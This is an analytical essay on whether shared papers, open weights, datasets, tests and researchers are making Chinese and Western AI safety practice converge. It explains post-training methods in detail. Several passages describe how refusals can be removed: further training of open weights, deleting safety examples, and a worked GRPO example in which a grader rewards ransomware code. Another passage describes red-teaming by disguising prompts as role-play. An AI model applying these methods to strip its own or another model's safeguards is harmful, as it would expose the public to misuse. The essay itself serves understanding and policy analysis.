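# Does shared research infrastructure make Chinese and Western AI safety practice converge?

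## What would count as convergence in safety practice?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are mostly American or Chinese, with a few in Europe. Their governments treat AI as a contest, but their engineers read the same papers, download each other's models and run many of the same tests. Each company also has some safety practice, meaning steps to limit the harm its systems could cause. These may include training systems to refuse certain requests, filtering their output, testing them before launch, restricting access to them and setting rules for staff. Some observers think this sharing is making Chinese and Western safety practice more alike. Others think the resemblance is shallow because the two groups of companies answer to governments that fear different things.

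Convergence means practice becoming more alike over time. Two developers who have both trained their chatbots to refuse bomb recipes since 2023 are similar, but they have not converged, because there was no gap to close. Any claim of convergence therefore needs measurements from at least two dates, and some idea of how much developers within one country differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese models on average refused 40% of a set of harmful requests in 2024 and Western models 70%, and that two years later the averages are 60% and 75%. The gap has halved, from 30 points to 15. But if individual models in each country are spread over 50 points, the national averages are not very informative. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which tested AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools), found that results varied widely within both the American and the Chinese group,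 and were more closely related to training decisions than to geography.

### How developers build and release a model

A chatbot runs on a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers set these numbers in stages. During pretraining, the network processes an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict what comes next, with its weights adjusted slightly after each error. It can then continue almost any text, including a malware tutorial, but it does not yet reliably answer questions or decline dangerous ones. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers show it good answers, score its attempts and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The tendency to refuse dangerous requests also comes mostly from this stage.

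According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models. Developers therefore compete hardest in post-training, which is also where they teach models most of their refusals.

Developers can release a finished model in two ways. With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's or a partner's servers, and the provider can log or filter the requests, ban abusers or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download. People often call this "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training data and training pipeline usually stay private. The framework,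 produced jointly by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, stresses that a developer can open a closed model later but can never reverse an open release. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further and remove its refusals without the original developer seeing it.

The main Chinese developers are Alibaba (whose models are called Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM; the company was formerly called Zhipu) and MiniMax, along with the technology giants Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance. The main Western developers are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, xAI and France's Mistral AI. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. Luong counts over 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing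 models. The division between Chinese and Western developers only loosely matches the one between open and closed models. Mistral is committed to open weights, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recounts that OpenAI planned an open-weight model and promised to test it under its internal safety policy. Alibaba has kept some models closed.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking engineers usually distinguish. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "this *anquan* is not that *anquan*"), distinguishes them by the direction of harm. Safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, while security concerns harm that the surroundings do to the system. Zhao, who works on cybersecurity at Wuhan University, gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers claim to have covered every hazard. An attacker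 could invalidate that claim by slipping in a software update that changes how the car perceives the road. A reviewer who sees only an "*anquan* problem" may ask for more hazard analysis without considering attackers. Zhao proposes using a separate word, *anbao*, for security.

In Chinese policy, "safety" (*anquan*) can also mean public order. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, their account of that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, that *anquan* has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to loss of control over AI, though they saw signs of change. Guo and Zhang (2026) tried to measure this in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*. They calculated which words in official policy texts from 2023 to 2025 appear within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict. In American texts, the words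 most strongly associated with "safety" were "robustness" and "reliability". For *anquan* they were "stability", "evaluation", "rights", "threat" and "filing", which means registration with a regulator. The associations are modest (0.242 for "stability", on a scale where 1 means two words always appear together). Governments wrote these texts, so the result is evidence of what officials want but provides little information about what engineers do.

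This makes statements of agreement hard to interpret. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed a set of *anquan* commitments, which the English version translated as "safety and security". The text of the pledge is consistent with two readings. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, took the pledge as a sign of real common ground on catastrophic risk. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, called this an "imagined convergence". He noted that ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed to a national standard whose list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values".

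Translators cannot fix this by picking the right English word. The ChinAI newsletter's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* prints both, as "Safety/Security". English usage is not stable either. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Statements that name the harm are easier to interpret. Rebecca Arcesati points out in DigiChina's *Forum* on the same Shanghai conference that "controllable AI" could refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi Jinping's speech there used the specific term for loss of control (失控), which is much harder to read as a remark about censorship. It was his first known use of the term about AI.

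Even a precise shared definition does not commit anyone to act on it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has a Chinese co-lead, a co-lead from Cambridge, and contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. Its glossary places loss of control, deception and self-replication under catastrophic risk, but the text carries a disclaimer that it represents no institution's position.

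### Five layers of practice

"Safety practice" covers too many things to judge as a whole, so it helps to split it into layers. For example, a user might ask a chatbot for a program to break into a particular company's mail server. Two hypothetical developers, A and B, have both prepared for such requests.

| Layer | What it covers | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | The method for shaping the model's behaviour | Shows the model sample refusals and rewards it for refusing | Does the same |
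| Target | The behaviour the developer wants to produce or prevent | Wants the model to refuse all working attack code | Wants it to refuse attack code only when the request names a victim |
| Testing | How the developer checks the model | Lets the model loose on a simulated company network | Asks a fixed list of questions and counts the refusals |
| Release | Who gets the model, and in what form | Keeps it on its own servers and watches for abuse | Publishes the weights |
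| Organisation | Who decides, and under what rules | Lets a safety team block a launch under a written policy | Leaves the decision to the product manager |

Both models refuse the mail-server request, so a survey that counted only such refusals would score A and B the same. But B helps a security tester who asks for attack code without naming a victim, while A refuses. Someone can also download B's weights and train its refusal of the mail-server request away. A company in either country could follow the practices in either column.

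In real cases, a difference in behaviour can have more than one explanation. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed a cyber incident involving OpenAI's systems. Graylin and colleagues report that the defenders used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 because a closed American model had refused to help with the defence. The two developers may have set different targets, with the American one forbidding more kinds of cyber help. Or the difference may have come from how the models were released, since a model run on the user's own machines has no provider's filter in front of it. The refusal alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

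### The two arguments

The case for convergence runs roughly as follows.

1. Developers in both places build on the same papers, weights, code and tests.
2. Refusals come from post-training, the stage that also makes a model useful, so a company that copies a recipe for a better assistant picks up much of the safety method with it.
3. Similar models fail in similar ways, so a remedy that works in one country should work in the other.
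4. Copying a published remedy is cheaper than inventing one, above all for companies short of computing power.
5. Tests carry a view of danger with them. A team that runs a published test for help with bioweapons has begun to measure that danger, and teams tend to improve what they measure.
6. So techniques become alike first, and testing and targets follow.

The argument depends most on the fifth premise, which is also the easiest to doubt because a developer can run a test and ignore the score. Some anecdotal evidence supports it. China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, an account of a 2026 tour of the main Chinese companies, describes a meeting with a developer whose chief worry was stopping an AI agent from hacking websites. The developer's team had drawn on work by METR, an American institute that measures what such agents can do.

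The opposing argument can grant nearly everything about technique.

1. A training method does not fix its own purpose. The procedure that teaches a model to refuse malware can also teach it to refuse a question about Taiwan.
2. The purpose comes from whoever can punish the developer, which means regulators, courts and customers.
3. Chinese regulators require public chatbots to pass an assessment before launch, and their rules aim mainly at prohibited content and ordinary security harms, much less at catastrophe.
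4. Staff and computing power are scarce, so required work crowds out optional work.
5. Better shared techniques therefore make each side better at its own task. Targets can drift apart while techniques grow alike.

Visitors have described this too. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, and technicians at Moonshot told the China Chatbot writer that AI safety research was "overrated", partly because the company had little computing power to spare. The second premise, that one state sets one target, looks shakier. If it were true, Chinese models should behave similarly on political subjects, but the same writer found Z.ai's and Moonshot's models more willing to discuss them than Alibaba's and DeepSeek's. The writer guesses that company culture explains the difference.

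Both arguments can be right about different layers of safety practice. They conflict over whether sharing techniques and tests also makes developers' targets converge, and over how much attention developers have left after meeting the state's demands.

### Four explanations for any similarity

Suppose some layer does turn out to have become more alike. Shared infrastructure is only one of the possible causes.

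If a practice spread through shared research infrastructure, we would expect Chinese developers to cite the source, reuse its code and adopt the method soon after publication. We would also expect them to lack methods that Western companies kept secret. Copied errors would be especially good evidence, because two teams rarely come up with the same odd threshold or faulty test question independently.

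Developers might instead have reached the same answer separately because they faced the same problem. If so, practices should appear when the problem does, regardless of what others have published, and should differ in their details. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, write that other jurisdictions are "independently reaching similar conclusions" to China's about catastrophic risk. But they also describe a Chinese risk framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI that uses WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two biology tests built largely in the United States. This complicates their claim, because even if the general worry arose separately, the framework relies on tests that were not developed separately in China.

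Shared outside pressure could also make practice converge. Companies that sell in the same markets face the same customers and laws, and governments care about their reputations. Xiaomeng Lu, writing in DigiChina's forum, suggests that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China's leaders have more reason to show that they share foreign audiences' concerns. If outside pressure explains convergence, practice should change when a law or market changes, and exporters should change before companies that sell only at home.

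The last possibility is imitation in name only, where a company publishes a safety framework (a policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards) but doesn't change its practice. Companies' documents would then grow more alike while their test results, staffing and launch decisions did not change. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and assume that a company with no public framework has no such safeguards. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) lists a safety framework for only one of five agents from companies incorporated in China, with the caveat that the others' compliance may not be public.

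The correct explanation matters for policy. If practice spreads through shared papers and models, cutting research ties between the United States and China would slow that spread. If developers solve the same problems separately, cutting those ties would change little. If foreign customers drive the change, access to markets matters more than access to papers. These causes can also combine within a single team. The developer who borrowed from METR had also built an internal safety framework, and had been working on the problem for months before Chinese regulators issued guidance on agents, which counts against domestic regulation as the trigger. Separating borrowing from independent invention would require knowing which parts of the framework came from METR and which the team had before reading METR's work.

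## What do Chinese and Western laboratories share?

Chinese and Western developers can pick up safety methods from each other by reading papers, downloading models or tests, or hiring people who have used the methods. Researchers have counted the papers, downloads and people in some detail, but their counts rarely separate safety work from everything else. The overall exchange is therefore easier to measure than the exchange of safety practices.

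### Papers and conferences

AI researchers usually post their papers online for free, so a team in Beijing can read about a method from San Francisco on the day its inventors announce it. They also meet at conferences. People who study the field most often count the authors at NeurIPS, whose 2025 meeting received 21,575 submissions and accepted 5,290, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation, followed by Google and then two other Beijing universities. Researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team, Princeton and the University of Washington led the three best papers, AI World reports.

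Chinese papers also have many readers outside the conferences. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* lists ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and Qwen as the main sources of the most popular papers on its site. (People go to Hugging Face for open models, so its readers probably favour companies that release them.)

The "mixture of experts" technique shows how ideas build up in public. A model that uses it contains many smaller networks and activates only a few of them at a time, which saves computing power. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) recount in *Beyond DeepSeek* that France's Mistral had already used the design when DeepSeek released a particularly effective version in December 2024 and January 2025. Any developer could then study DeepSeek's version. But this method makes models cheaper and has no direct bearing on safety.

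Laboratories share safety research in the same way. Graylin and colleagues note that leading Chinese universities publish internationally on alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside the network). The government-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory has a safety programme, AI45, that includes work on interpretability and robot safety. Chinese and Western engineers can therefore read each other's safety research. University papers are weak evidence about companies, though, because academics seldom decide what goes into a commercial model.

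### Open weights

Open weights first flowed mainly from West to East. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, many Chinese laboratories built their first models on Meta's open-weight model Llama and its architecture after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Within three years, open weights were flowing mainly from East to West.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the most careful count, which tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2025 users had downloaded the American models 177 million times and the Chinese ones 97 million times. The Chinese total passed the American one that summer, and by March 2026 the Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and the American ones 723 million. The report also counted derivatives, which are modified versions that other people train from an existing model. Chinese models were the starting point for 10% of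 new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same small model each night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that copies a large model to its own servers once to serve millions of customers may add only one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, small by current standards, account for about three quarters of all downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. When Lambert and Brand compared large models only with others of similar size, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had exceptionally high downloads, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 had fewer than the norm.

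Data on actual requests still favour the Chinese models. OpenRouter is an American service that passes users' requests to whichever model they choose. Lambert and Brand found that, among the leading open models there, the Chinese share of the text processed rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites a later figure from a congressional report. In August 2026, 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers shop around between models, so they are unlikely to be typical of American users.

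Alibaba's latest figures for Qwen are much higher than Hugging Face's. Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 up to its August report, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. Alibaba claims 3 billion. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, gives the period as the past six months, while CCPIT calls the figure a running total across all platforms. The running total is easier to reconcile with Hugging Face's number. Alibaba also claims more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice the 151,448 that Hugging Face found on its own site, in a passage that Constellation Research quotes. By either count, a great many developers outside Alibaba now build on its models.

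Some prominent American companies build on Chinese models. The legal AI firm Harvey based its first in-house model on Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to Chen's *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (2026), published in China's state-run *Global Times*. The coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning where the model came from. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how a developer routed Cursor's traffic through his own server and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5". Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that, according to a Cursor vice-president, about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into Moonshot's base and the rest into Cursor's own training.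 Such dependence can be brief. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor has begun training models from scratch.

A downloaded model comes with whatever refusals its developer trained into it. Cursor trained Moonshot's model so much further that it is hard to tell from outside how much of Moonshot's safety training was left. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that in 2025 Alibaba and DeepSeek moved from restrictive terms to Apache 2.0 and MIT, two standard software licences that allow anyone to modify and redistribute the models. Neither licence requires users to keep a model's refusals.

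The buyers' accounts of their choices also suggest that they are not importing safety practice. The congressional report that Uren discusses covers Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's parent company, which all said they chose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. DoorDash told the committees that it treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted, checks the model files for tampering, and places several overlapping guardrails around the model. These are ordinary precautions for software from an outside supplier, and DoorDash added them itself. So an American company can use a Chinese model in its product and keep its own safety practice.

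### The outputs of closed models

Competitors can also learn from closed models, because anyone with an account can collect their answers. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, saves the replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale without permission. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Z.ai and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot denies that the gains in Kimi K3 came from distillation and credits architectural changes. The accusers compete with the companies they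 accuse, so their claims deserve some caution.

If the accusations are right, distillation affects post-training, which matters most for safety because models learn most of their refusals there. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would affect some Chinese laboratories' post-training first. A large collection of Claude's answers would include refusals, and a model trained on the whole collection could learn to refuse similar requests. But a developer who only wants better coding can collect only coding answers, or delete the refusals before training.

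### Code, datasets and guard models

Developers usually keep the code behind a particular model private, but general-purpose training tools are easier to get. ByteDance publishes verl, a library for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that scores a model's attempts. Hugging Face publishes a comparable library called TRL. Engineers who use these libraries still have to supply the scoring rule, so sharing a library spreads the technique without determining what a model is trained to do.

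Safety datasets define more of what counts as safe behavior. A typical one contains harmful requests, possible answers, and labels for which answers are acceptable. Anthropic and researchers at Peking University have both published such data. Guard models also include a definition of safety. They are separate, usually small models that classify a user's request or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are both free to download. A company that installs a guard model without changes adopts the model's list of harms. If the company's regulator has a different list, the company has to add categories or ignore some.

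Datasets and guard models are a good place to look for copied errors. Suppose a published dataset labels a harmless question about household bleach as a request for a chemical weapon. Any model trained on the dataset may then refuse that question. The same mistaken refusal in several models would be much stronger evidence of borrowing than a company's statement that it "uses open safety data."

### Test suites

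Developers can also share tests and the software that runs them. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, an open-source program for testing models. A test written in Inspect includes a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them (perhaps with tools such as a command line) and a method of scoring the results. Another team can download the test and run it on its own model. The two teams' scores are comparable if they use the same settings.

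The nearest Chinese equivalent is OpenCompass, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Graylin and colleagues say it covers hundreds of benchmarks for open and closed models, with more depth in Chinese than its foreign counterparts. At the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented a single process for testing general ability, safety, agent behaviour and tool use. Zeng Yi's group in Beijing has built a different suite, ForesightSafety Bench, as part of work on severe risks such as highly autonomous agents.

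This kind of software can hold any questions, so their source matters. The biology tests in the risk framework from the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI are mostly American, a clear case of questions moving from West to East. A laboratory can adopt such a test without adopting a pass mark or a rule about what happens when a model fails.

The scoreboards on which companies compete most visibly don't measure safety. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meinhardt and colleagues report that in December 2025 the best models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic were statistically tied there with the best from Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and Baidu, though they warn that developers can game such rankings. Competing for the same votes gives these companies a similar idea of a good assistant, but little reason to find out whether a model could help someone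 build a weapon.

### People

Researchers who change jobs can bring knowledge that never appears in a paper, such as which tests a team trusts or who has to approve a launch. The main studies of these moves use NeurIPS authors as a sample of leading researchers and treat the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin.

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) compared the 2019 and 2022 conferences. The share of leading researchers who came from China rose from 29% to 47%. The share working outside their home country fell by 13 percentage points, to 42%.

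In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up the 2019 sample of 675 authors from 175 randomly chosen papers. Exactly 100 of them had taken a first degree in China and were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten worked for Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The ten included two start-up founders, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors. Although few researchers returned, several of those who did were in positions to shape a whole organisation.

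A 2019 cohort doesn't include people who finished their degrees later, and more of them seem to be staying in China from the start. In the 2019 sample, 37% of researchers with Chinese first degrees were at Chinese institutions. By 2025, nearly 70% had remained in China, according to figures from *The Economist* in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Half of the researchers presenting at that year's conference had begun their careers in China.

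DeepSeek's staff fit this pattern. Hoover Institution (2026) traced 356 authors from the company's seven main papers and found career records for 271 of them. Of these, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty authors had held an American affiliation at some point, often briefly. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston's first version of the study, covered five papers and found that 63% of the authors with American ties had spent only one year in the United States.

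The Hoover team's DeepSeek study found that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's findings, because they started with people in America and asked who left, while the Hoover team started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company, most of whom one would expect to find in China. The Hoover figure is useful for describing DeepSeek but is almost no help in estimating how likely a Chinese researcher in California is to go home.

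Most movement of researchers from China to America happened years ago, when Chinese graduates went there and stayed. KrASIA cites an estimate that 38% of leading researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. Some of what people call Western safety practice is therefore probably the work of people who studied in China.

None of these studies recorded whether anyone worked on safety, so we have to look at individual careers for that. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who left, is the best-known case. He finished his first degree at Tsinghua in 2015, then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was lead author on widely cited papers with some of the field's most influential researchers. In 2023 he founded Moonshot in China. Sheehan and Zhuang use his career to show how closely the two research communities are connected, and their account is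 persuasive about skills and contacts.

Yang's case offers much less support for the idea that safety practice moved with him. He did his doctorate before ChatGPT, when there were no public chatbots of this kind to train in refusals. He also came from a university, and a doctoral student has no occasion to learn how a company reviews a launch, as someone who had spent three years at Google or Anthropic would. In 2026, technicians at Moonshot told a visitor that safety research was "overrated", though that was one conversation with a few employees, and Yang may think differently. A more informative case would be a Chinese developer that changed how it tested or released its models after hiring someone from a Western company's safety team.

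### Having a method and using it

All of these channels give developers access to methods, but establishing whether anyone uses those methods usually requires a different kind of evidence.

Hugging Face's defence with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 cyber incident is a documented case of use. We know which model the defenders used, what they used it for and why they chose it. (What crossed the border was a Chinese model that served a safety purpose, and the defenders didn't need to know anything about Z.ai's own safety practice to use it.)

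Access to OpenCompass is much better documented than its use. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains large models itself, so it has the engineering skill to examine other developers' models closely, and it has built OpenCompass to do so. But Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand an unreleased model from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Baidu, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. A developer could still run the tests voluntarily and act on the results. Evidence of this would be, for example, a company postponing a launch or retraining a model because of a bad score.

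## Does safety training travel with shared training recipes?

Many Chinese developers publish a technical report with each major model that describes how they trained it and cites the work they built on. These reports are better evidence than download counts because they record methods that a team used. They show training methods moving in both directions between China and the West. The reports usually contain much less about which requests the developers taught their models to refuse.

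### How post-training teaches a model to refuse

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the training pattern that most chatbots still follow. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI started from GPT-3, a text predictor, and trained it in three steps.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained the model to imitate them. Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning.
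2. The model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. The team used the rankings to train a second network, called a reward model, which scores an answer by predicting how people would rank it.
3. The model answered more prompts and the reward model scored the answers. An algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) then adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is the reinforcement learning step.

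The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Safety enters through the people who write and rank the answers. A contractor can write a refusal as the ideal answer to a request for a bomb recipe, or rank a refusal above a helpful reply. PPO uses only the resulting scores, and it works the same way whatever behavior they reward.

The contractors' instructions therefore matter a great deal. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first while collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If OpenAI had used the second set of instructions in training, the same people and software would probably have produced a more cautious model.

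Ranking answers by hand is slow, and someone has to read the harmful ones. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used a model for much of this work. They wrote a short list of principles, and the model criticised its own answers against a principle and rewrote them. The team used the rewritten answers for supervised training. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted a principle better, and these choices replaced human rankings of harmlessness in training the reward model. A developer who uses this method can change what a model refuses by editing the principles and retraining.

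Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) at Stanford simplified the procedure further with *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. A small team can do this with a downloaded dataset and no reinforcement learning.

The safety part of such a dataset can be small. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) post-trained their models on public data assembled for OLMo 3, an American open model. Safety examples made up 150,000 of the 2.15 million conversations (7%) and 26,000 of the 270,000 preference pairs they used for DPO (just under 10%). Another team could delete those examples, keep the rest of the recipe and produce a capable assistant with far less training in refusal.

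Safety data also determines which dangers a model learns about. The OLMo safety examples mostly concern toxic content and requests for dangerous help. One model that Tice and colleagues had pretrained on many stories of AI systems behaving well did slightly worse on questions about deception and power-seeking after this post-training. They attribute the decline to the mismatch between those stories and the post-training data. So a developer in any country who downloads this dataset gets some protection against misuse but little against a model that deceives its operators.

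### The same algorithm with a different grader

DeepSeek's best-known addition to these methods is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. PPO normally needs another large network, called a critic, to estimate how well the model should be expected to do on a prompt. GRPO saves the cost of the critic. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the group:

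$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The result, $A_i$, is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

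Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user asks for ransomware and the model produces four answers, two that refuse and two that supply working code. One grader gives a reward of 1 for a refusal and 0 for code, so the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The advantage of a refusal is (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and the advantage of an answer with code is (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. Now suppose another developer uses a grader with the opposite preference and changes nothing else.

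| Answer | Reward from a grader that favours refusal | Advantage | Reward from a grader that favours code | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuses | 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2. Refuses | 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3. Supplies code | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| 4. Supplies code | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |

Two developers can use the same prompt, the same answers and the same algorithm, but with different graders one can train a model to refuse to write ransomware and the other can train it to comply. A grader that penalised political answers would fit into the procedure just as easily.

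The illustration also helps explain why supervised examples usually come first. If all four answers supplied the code, the first grader would give each a 0. No answer would be better than the group average, so the model would learn nothing from the prompt. The model has to produce some refusals before GRPO can reinforce them, and the simplest way to get them is to show it examples.

Developers change the algorithm when it suits them. The formula for training agents in *GLM-5* (2026), by Z.ai's engineers, subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. In the ransomware illustration, this would halve the advantages to +0.5 and −0.5 without changing their signs. For GLM-5.2, Z.ai switched to PPO with a critic. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the tasks had become so long that the team divided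 attempts into pieces, which made them hard to average. A developer can make either change without altering what the model refuses.

### Borrowed methods

The clearest example of a Western safety method reaching a Chinese developer is in DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model. It is good evidence of borrowing because DeepSeek's engineers wrote that they had used Anthropic's constitutional approach and cited Bai and colleagues for it. The engineers had the model vote on the quality of answers and used the votes as feedback.

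Anthropic developed the method to make a model harmless, but the benefit DeepSeek reported was better performance in subjective evaluations, which cover things like open-ended writing and conversation. DeepSeek may have included harmlessness among its principles too, but its account is mainly about improving the general quality of answers.

Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5, also from December 2024, describes training that combined American and Chinese methods. Its engineers used Stanford's DPO and then GRPO, which DeepSeek had published less than a year earlier. Their criteria for judging answers included harmlessness and avoiding bias, along with truthfulness, helpfulness, relevance and conciseness. The French company Mistral also used a modified version of GRPO to train its Magistral reasoning models in 2025.

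The engineers in these cases probably did not invent their methods independently, since they cite one another and use the same names and formulas. They also adopted new methods quickly. This is strong evidence that training techniques have converged. To tell whether developers are also training for the same behavior, we need to know what they put into their examples and graders.

### What developers disclose about safety training

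DeepSeek published two versions of its report on R1, its reasoning model. The first appeared online in January 2025 and gave safety only a few sentences. After training R1 to reason, the team ran another round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, it checked the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. The team also reported that R1 scored lower than V3 on a test of factual questions in Chinese because safety training had led it to refuse some of them.

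The second version, published in *Nature* in September 2025 after peer review, contains much more. It reports that DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts, with answers labelled safe or unsafe under its own guidelines, to train a separate safety reward model. The supplement adds results on public safety tests and describes a filter that DeepSeek runs around the model on its own service. Gibney (2025) reported in *Nature*'s *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that the team had added details about safety in response to reviewers' comments. Here a shared research institution changed what a Chinese developer disclosed, but DeepSeek had trained the model before the reviewers saw the paper.

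DeepSeek's later report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is less informative about safety. It has chapters on architecture, infrastructure, pretraining and post-training, but none on safety. For tasks with no simple right answer, DeepSeek dropped the usual reward model and trained the model itself to judge answers using written rubrics. Those rubrics could include rewards for refusing dangerous requests. The team also trained more than ten specialist models and merged them into one. One of these could have specialised in safety, but the report's examples are mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions.

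Z.ai's engineers are more explicit about their aims. *GLM-5* divides the goals of general reinforcement learning into correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks, such as translation and role-playing. It does not name safety as a separate goal. The engineers combined fixed rules with two kinds of model-based grader, and used answers by human experts as a guide to style. Any of these could reward a refusal, but the paper's description focuses on making the assistant pleasant and accurate.

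Moonshot disclosed a more usable safety recipe in its July 2025 report on Kimi K2. Staff wrote starting prompts about dangers such as violence, fraud and discrimination. One model then rewrote the prompts as more sophisticated attacks, for example by disguising them as role-play. Kimi answered, and a third model judged whether the answer passed. Another company could copy this procedure from the description. Moonshot also tested the result with Promptfoo, an American open-source tool for attacking models. Yet a year after the report, Moonshot technicians told a visitor that safety research was "overrated". They may have seen this work as ordinary post-training rather than safety research.

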